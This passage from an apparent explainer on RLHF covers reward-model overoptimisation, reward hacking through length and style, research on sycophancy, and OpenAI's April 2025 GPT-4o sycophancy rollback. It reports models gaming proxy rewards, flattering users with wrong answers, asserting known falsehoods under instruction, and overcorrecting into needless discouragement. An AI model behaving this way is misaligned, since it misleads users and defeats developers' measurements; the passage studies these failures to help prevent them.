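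With N = 4, the long algebra answer wins if it appears at least once, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The vague answer wins only if it comes up all four times, which happens 13% of the time. The mean reward is 1.21. When no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the original model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that for bounded rewards, and under some regularity conditions, best-of-N comes close to the exact solution above as N grows.

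### When a higher reward means worse answers

So far the example has included only rewards. Suppose the long explanation contains a sign error that the reward model missed. The true values of the three answers, meaning how much good they do the student, are 0 for the vague one, 1 for the short one and −0.5 for the long one. The exact solution then gives these results:

| | Vague | Short | Long | Mean reward | Mean true value |
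|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | −0.06 |

Light training helps a little because it moves probability away from the vague answer, and some of it goes to the good one. The true value peaks at about 0.265, when β is near 2.7. Stronger training, with a lower β, moves most of the probability to the long answer. When β is below about 1.4, the student would have been better off with the untrained model.

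Overoptimisation means training a model so hard against a proxy reward that the proxy keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who watches only the mean reward sees it improve with each row of the table.

This can also happen when the weights never change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it for methods like best-of-N as a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. In the algebra example, the mean true value peaks at 0.38 with N = 3 and drops to −0.22 with N = 16. Best-of-3 has almost the same mean reward as training at β = 1 but a much higher true value, because it returns the short answer 51% of the time instead of 38%.

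### The first careful measurements

In a real system, nobody knows the values in the last column of that table, and estimating them from human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human raters. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion weights, as the true or "gold" scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

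The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* determines the early gains and *b* the later losses. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

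Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so policies trained against them lost less to overoptimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods are optimising.

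At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the widely used KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

They also considered why the gold score falls at all, since random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 2 points above average will then be only about 1 point better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer. The researchers attribute most of the decline to policies producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens.

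The gold model is also a neural network trained on human ratings, so it may share some of the proxies' mistakes. Because the experiment treats the gold model as the truth, it leaves out cases where the raters themselves were misled, which a later section covers.

### What later work has found

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. These win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted them well. When β allowed the models to move far from the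 reference, most did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better and showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO, one of the related methods.

A small example in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison where the first beat the second and one where the second beat the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives those two equal probability. The loss is the same whether the policy gives each a probability of one half or gives both almost none and puts nearly everything on the third answer, which nobody has rated.

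A related problem arises when the policy changes during training but the reward model does not. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited ratings, if those ratings cover only the starting model's answers. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model to make it more accurate on the policy's current answers. This raised the final reward without any new ratings, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

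How far should a developer optimise with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for a simplified setting in which the true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Raising K far above ln M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

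They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score from best-of-N closely followed √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while ln M explained 99.0% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. It also shares the main limitation of the 2022 work, which is that a reward model stood in for people.

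### When the KL penalty protects, and when it fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. It proves that the penalty can be enough if the errors are independent of the true value and light-tailed, which means that extreme errors become rare at least exponentially fast. If the value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, lowering β keeps improving the answers.

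When errors are heavy-tailed, extreme scores are more common, and the KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the reference model gives answers with a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy could behave as before 99% of the time and give answers scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. Its mean reward would rise by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.15 nats. Another policy could get the same minimum increase by giving answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 replies, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If those huge scores are errors, users get answers that are no better than before, and the KL divergence is too small to be much use in detecting the problem. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With a light tail, where the probability of a reward above *t* is e⁻ᵗ, each of those policies would have a divergence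 of about 10 nats.

The two open reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score very highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. They could not search every sequence, but the results are some evidence that the catastrophic case is uncommon in practice.

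Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score fell in 2022 because the errors were not independent of quality. In their example, mediocre answers get noisy scores, while very good and very bad answers get accurate ones. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and strong optimisation selects those. In the algebra example, the only answer with an error in its score is also the worst of the three. The KL penalty limits how much probability that answer can gain, but the penalty does not depend on whether the gain is deserved.

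Heavy tails would be easy to miss, because the usual accuracy tests check only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their signs, which stretches the extremes but leaves every ranking unchanged. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the stretched scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the quality of its answers. Quality rose and then collapsed with the ordinary KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. However, they used the same β throughout, and the Rényi divergences they tested are at least as large as the KL divergence for any given policy, so part of the benefit may simply come from a larger penalty.

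Another approach is to lower the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this, in which the average runs over the plausible scores for an answer:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If three reward models all score an answer 1, its adjusted reward is 1. If they score it 2, 2 and −1, the mean is still 1, but at β = 1 the adjusted reward is about 0. The adjustment helps only when their scores differ. If all three give the long algebra answer high scores, its adjusted reward stays high.

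*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes similar caution for best-of-N, offering a pessimistic alternative that limits how strongly the method can favour high-scoring answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge answers by how often they win comparisons rather than by their average true reward, and prove that a simple variant of best-of-N eliminates reward hacking by that standard. The guarantee concerns winning comparisons, so it does not rule out an answer that wins them but still misleads the student.

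### Length and style

Most overoptimisation in chatbots looks ordinary. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. Gao and colleagues report that policies in other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

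*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups verbosity, excessive politeness and formatting tricks with sycophancy, which the next section covers. All are surface features that correlate with high ratings and are easier to produce than better reasoning. They aren't always faults. The RLHF Book contrasts an early model's one-sentence advice on sleeping better with a richer answer that has headings, a numbered list and a simple rule to remember. Many readers would prefer the richer answer, and human feedback training is good at teaching such styles. They become a problem when the model is rewarded for style regardless of content.

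The most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Suppose 1.5 of the long algebra answer's 2 points came from its length and formatting. Removing those points lowers its reward to 0.5 and raises the mean true value from 0.21 to 0.46 at β = 1, and from −0.06 to 0.67 at β = 0.5. Stronger optimisation now helps the student, because the best answer has the highest reward.

Real corrections are cruder, since a length penalty penalises useful detail as well as padding. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, lists length normalisation as the standard remedy for this kind of exploitation. In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO. The model did better in comparisons that adjusted for length, but it still overoptimised. They also found that length explained more of the preferences of smaller models than of larger ones, so a more capable model may need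 less correction.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a penalty that favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. In training on school mathematics problems, a policy without any such penalty focused too much on the part of the reward for correct formatting, and its answers became less accurate. The penalty prevented this. In separate tests with reward models, the penalty did better than a KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak.

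Developers can also collect new ratings as the policy changes, so raters see the padded answers and can reject them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by *b d* ln *k*. The gain depends on raters noticing the problem. If they also prefer the long explanation and miss its sign error, each new round of ratings will reinforce such answers.

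## Sycophancy as a test of what ratings reward

Suppose the student finishes the two equations and types, "I got x = 2 and y = 0.5. Is that right?" These values satisfy the first equation, because 6 + 1 = 7, but in the second they give 16 instead of 1. A tutor that replies "Exactly right, well done!" is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with or praising a user when it should correct or question them. Sycophancy is a good test of human feedback training because a rater can see immediately that an answer is encouraging, but has to check the second equation to see that it is wrong.

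### What counts as sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is often correct. If the student had typed x = 1 and y = 2, "Exactly right" would have been the right reply. Politeness is also different from sycophancy, since a tutor can compliment the student's neat working and still point out that the second equation fails. If a model would have solved the equations wrongly without any hint from the student, its wrong answer is an ordinary error rather than sycophancy. Researchers usually separate the two by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changes.

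Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran four tests of this kind on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on a maths solution, an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests.

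A changed answer isn't always a fault, because a user's doubt can be evidence that something is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore judge the user's claim as well as the response. An AI grader first classifies the claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or a personal experience that nobody else can check. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for a challenge. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

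### Whether raters favour agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy has three premises: raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference from their choices, and training against the reward model makes the policy agree more often. Any one could be false while the other two are true.

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public ratings of helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage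 points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then gave crowd workers a user's misconception and two replies, one that endorsed it persuasively and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up and did not necessarily share the user's belief, so some may have chosen the wrong answer because they found it convincing. Ratings can therefore reward sycophancy even if raters do not like flattery.

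Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the preference for agreeable replies in three datasets. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, contains choices by crowd workers. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors comparing replies to their own questions. Community Alignment, whose designers wanted to study diverse values, contains choices by people in five countries. For every pair of replies where the user had made a claim, the researchers asked which reply was more agreeable. The margin is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

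| Margin in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral one was invalid, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its largest margin in the table is for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel.

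One possible reason is that Arena visitors judge replies to their own messages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that ratings become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people favour replies that match what they already believe. The Arena figures fit this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters.

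### Whether the reward model learns it

Anthropic had trained Claude 2 using a preference model that learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested this preference model and found that it preferred the sycophantic reply over a brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation over the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

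These replies were unusually likely to score well because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a similar preference model scored highest. The 95% figure also reflects a preference for detail, since the brief corrections gave no reasons. The 45% figure is better evidence that a reward model can score a well-written falsehood above a well-written correction.

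Shapira and colleagues measured how often three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion weights, score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They used questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a correction, then compared the average rewards. The agreeing responses scored higher on about 30 to 40% of prompts, and the rate was similar for all three reward models.

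The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so some of the gap may come from the encouraging style of the agreeing ones. Some prompts also contained no real mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. But even if 30 to 40% is somewhat too high, the reward model still gets a large minority of cases wrong, although it usually favours correction.

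### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out what training does with such a gap. Their theory starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight. Here it keeps its earlier meaning.)

Take one prompt in which the user is wrong, and let *p* be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreeing is *p*′, where

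$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more likely exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting answer, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 2.72 at β = 0.5. Suppose the untrained tutor tells the student that x = 2 and y = 0.5 is right 30% of the time. Training at β = 0.5 raises the odds of agreeing from 0.43 to 1.16, and the probability from 30% to 54%. At β = 0.1, the probability would rise to about 98%. If correcting answers scored 0.5 more instead, training at β = 0.5 would cut the probability of agreeing to 14%.

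Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that about 62 of 100 raters prefer the answer that agrees with the student. A modest majority of raters can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees, if training is strong enough. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agrees only 1% of the time, because it solves the equations reliably whatever the student says, would rise to 2.7% at β = 0.5.

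With light training, whether agreement becomes more or less likely depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Strong training gives rare high scores more influence. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 except for one in twenty that scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and under light training (β = 5) its probability rises from 30% to 33%. Under stronger training (β = 1) it falls to 12%, because probability shifts to the few high-scoring corrections. If the rare high scores belong to agreeing answers instead, strong training can produce sycophancy even with a reward model that looks harmless because it scores corrections higher on average.

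If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters correctly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few near-unanimous rejections can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if agreeing answers win 62% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 0.1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd, agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall and the average gap is −0.25.

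To test the theory, the researchers divided their prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that didn't. They then used best-of-N sampling with a separate model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

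The theory helps explain why Sharma and colleagues had mixed results with the Claude 2 preference model. Best-of-N sampling against it reduced two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with suggested answers and repeating misattributions, but biased feedback and repeated misattributions became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. If the reward gap varies by prompt, human feedback training has no single effect on sycophancy, and a developer has to measure the gap on the prompts that matter.

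### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the tutor example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the gap, and it returns the probability of agreeing from 54% to 30%. The penalty does not change the ranking within each group, so a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

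The aim is modest, since the tutor still confirms the wrong answer 30% of the time. To apply the penalty, the developer also has to know which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them. If the developer penalised all agreement, the tutor would start doubting students who were right. Agreement can be hard to detect when a response endorses a view only by hedging or leaving things out, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived their penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

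### Do the two studies conflict?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the margins they found weaken the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, while Shapira and colleagues describe how human feedback makes models more sycophantic. Most of this disagreement arises because they measured different things. The Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues covers all kinds of claims, many of them valid, in conversations that people rated. Shapira and colleagues chose prompts meant to contain a mistaken belief and used responses written to agree or disagree with it. Raters can prefer agreement only slightly on average even if a reward model strongly prefers it on some prompts that contain a mistaken belief.

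A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 59% of pairs that weren't tied, which fits a reward gap of about 0.35. If the same gap applied to the student's wrong answer, with everything else equal, training at β = 0.5 would raise a 30% chance of agreeing to almost 50%. It might not apply, because many of those raters were rewarding agreement with users who were right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

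Researchers still disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from human preferences. The Meta researchers audited ratings without training on them, so they can't settle this, but they found two other sources of sycophancy.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge, which Shapira and colleagues regard as promising, doesn't remove sycophancy if the judge's written criteria also reward agreement. Researchers searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Although the request never mentioned sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared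 with 36.9% when the rubrics emphasised their opposites. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

The second source needs no training. The researchers gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 for GPT-4o mini and 7.0 on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and maths separated the user's profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points. The profile had the largest effect on behaviour in the study, although this effect can't be compared directly with the preference margins, which describe raters' choices. The users were synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often real users get flattered.

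### Where in training sycophancy appears

If ratings were the main cause, sycophancy should appear mostly when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

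In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points in preference training and by 11.7 in a later stage that used automatically checked rewards. Human ratings played no direct part in that later stage, but they may have influenced an earlier one, supervised fine-tuning. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. The models they studied were also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

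*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) instead reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges during DPO training. Six related methods produced at least as much sycophancy, and removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had only a weak effect. Filtering out flattering comparisons may not be enough if apparently neutral ones can also make a model more sycophantic.

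Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "sycophancy" for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even purely pretrained models shifted towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, so this deference comes from pretraining.

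When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model dropped them more often than its pretrained version did. If the user named another answer, several models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced this tendency to give way, which preference training then reduced in the Tülu 3 models and increased in OLMo 2.

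Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a low rate of changed answers as resistance to pressure. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the margin by which the model favors its own choice. Post-training made those margins much larger, so models changed their answers less in response to a claim in the prompt, even though many of them gave the claim as much weight as before, or more. Larger margins would also make a model working as a tutor less likely to correct a wrong answer when a student pointed out the mistake.

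These results show that ratings are one of several causes of sycophancy. Preference training can increase or reduce it, and a developer who fixes only the reward model will miss the sycophancy that came from pretraining and example answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

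OpenAI trained its models against several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

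An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and user feedback scores agreement two points above a correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it favours agreement by 0.2. Changing only the weights therefore reverses the direction in which training pushes the model. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

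The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they shared a weakness with the new reward signal. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

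Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch checks did not include one for sycophancy. Despite the testers' impressions, it launched the update because the metrics were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers trusting the metrics over the testers to be OpenAI's biggest mistake.

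By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Altman's wording suggests the problem had started before the April update. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

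The system prompt may have been part of the cause as well as the first remedy. Willison published a comparison of the prompt before and after the change, which shows that the earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference during the conversation. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had then found an antidote. OpenAI's longer account focuses on training. It includes no comparison that separates the effect of the prompt from that of the new weights, and no test of the thumbs-up signal apart from the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can hide sycophancy from a developer, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy the thumbs-up signal caused.

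In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts, and let users choose among several personalities. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI added changes to the launch process. It would test for sycophancy before release and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

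Under those commitments, the judgement of a few testers can override the approval of many users. Offering a choice of personalities instead lets users' preferences prevail, because a user who enjoys flattery can select the most flattering personality.

### Remedies in training

The obvious first step is to improve the ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the views of more raters or giving each rater more help, to make persuasive errors easier to catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid and rebalancing it, so that training doesn't reward agreement with claims that need correction. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate replies to their own prompts, independent raters should also help, though none of these studies tested this directly.

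A developer can also change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This made the Claude 2 preference model choose less sycophantic responses in best-of-N sampling, without any new ratings. It still fell well short of an ideal model that always preferred truthful responses. For the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 candidates from a model told to be sycophantic, the preference model without the added exchange selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. The ideal model would have done so about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions none of the candidates was truthful.

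Yang and colleagues argue for addressing sycophancy earlier, in the texts and example answers used before preference training. In their analysis, the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all for supervised fine-tuning, and often featured personas, named individuals and words such as "glad" and "pleased". Removing such material might make a model less agreeable in conversations where warmth does no harm. It also would not remove the deference that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models. Some of that deference is useful, since a professor is usually a better source than an unreliable stranger.

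In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about adjusting rewards. In their theory, a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy can settle into stable sycophancy, and larger rewards or penalties don't reliably end it.

### How recent models measure

OpenAI's later models were less sycophantic on the company's own tests. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* gives preliminary results from real use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI's launch checks for the April update did not include a measure of sycophancy.

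The Meta study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. The messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

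Reducing sycophancy can make a model too discouraging. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err towards discouragement. A tutor that finds fault with a correct answer has not become more honest. Progress also depends on where the pressure comes from. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow a system prompt instruction to assert claims it could recognise as false.

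## What a system prompt is and what it can change

The operator of the algebra tutor can change the text that comes before the student's first message, but usually can't change the model's weights, choose its raters or adjust its rewards.

### The text the model receives

The model receives a conversation as one continuous text, although a chat window shows separate messages. For the tutor, that text begins with a marker that opens the system's turn, followed by the operator's words, perhaps "Guide the student one step at a time and don't give the answer", and a marker that closes the turn. Another pair of markers surrounds the student's message, which contains the two equations. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, one token at a time, until it produces the closing marker. When the student replies, the operator's software sends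 the whole text again with the new messages at the end, so the system prompt is part of the input for every answer.

In the format that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes, the application, not the model, labels each message with the role of its speaker. An operator can insert "assistant" messages that the model did not write, for example to give it a sample of good tutoring. Users may not know that the operator's messages exist, and the model cannot determine whether the operator and the user are different people.

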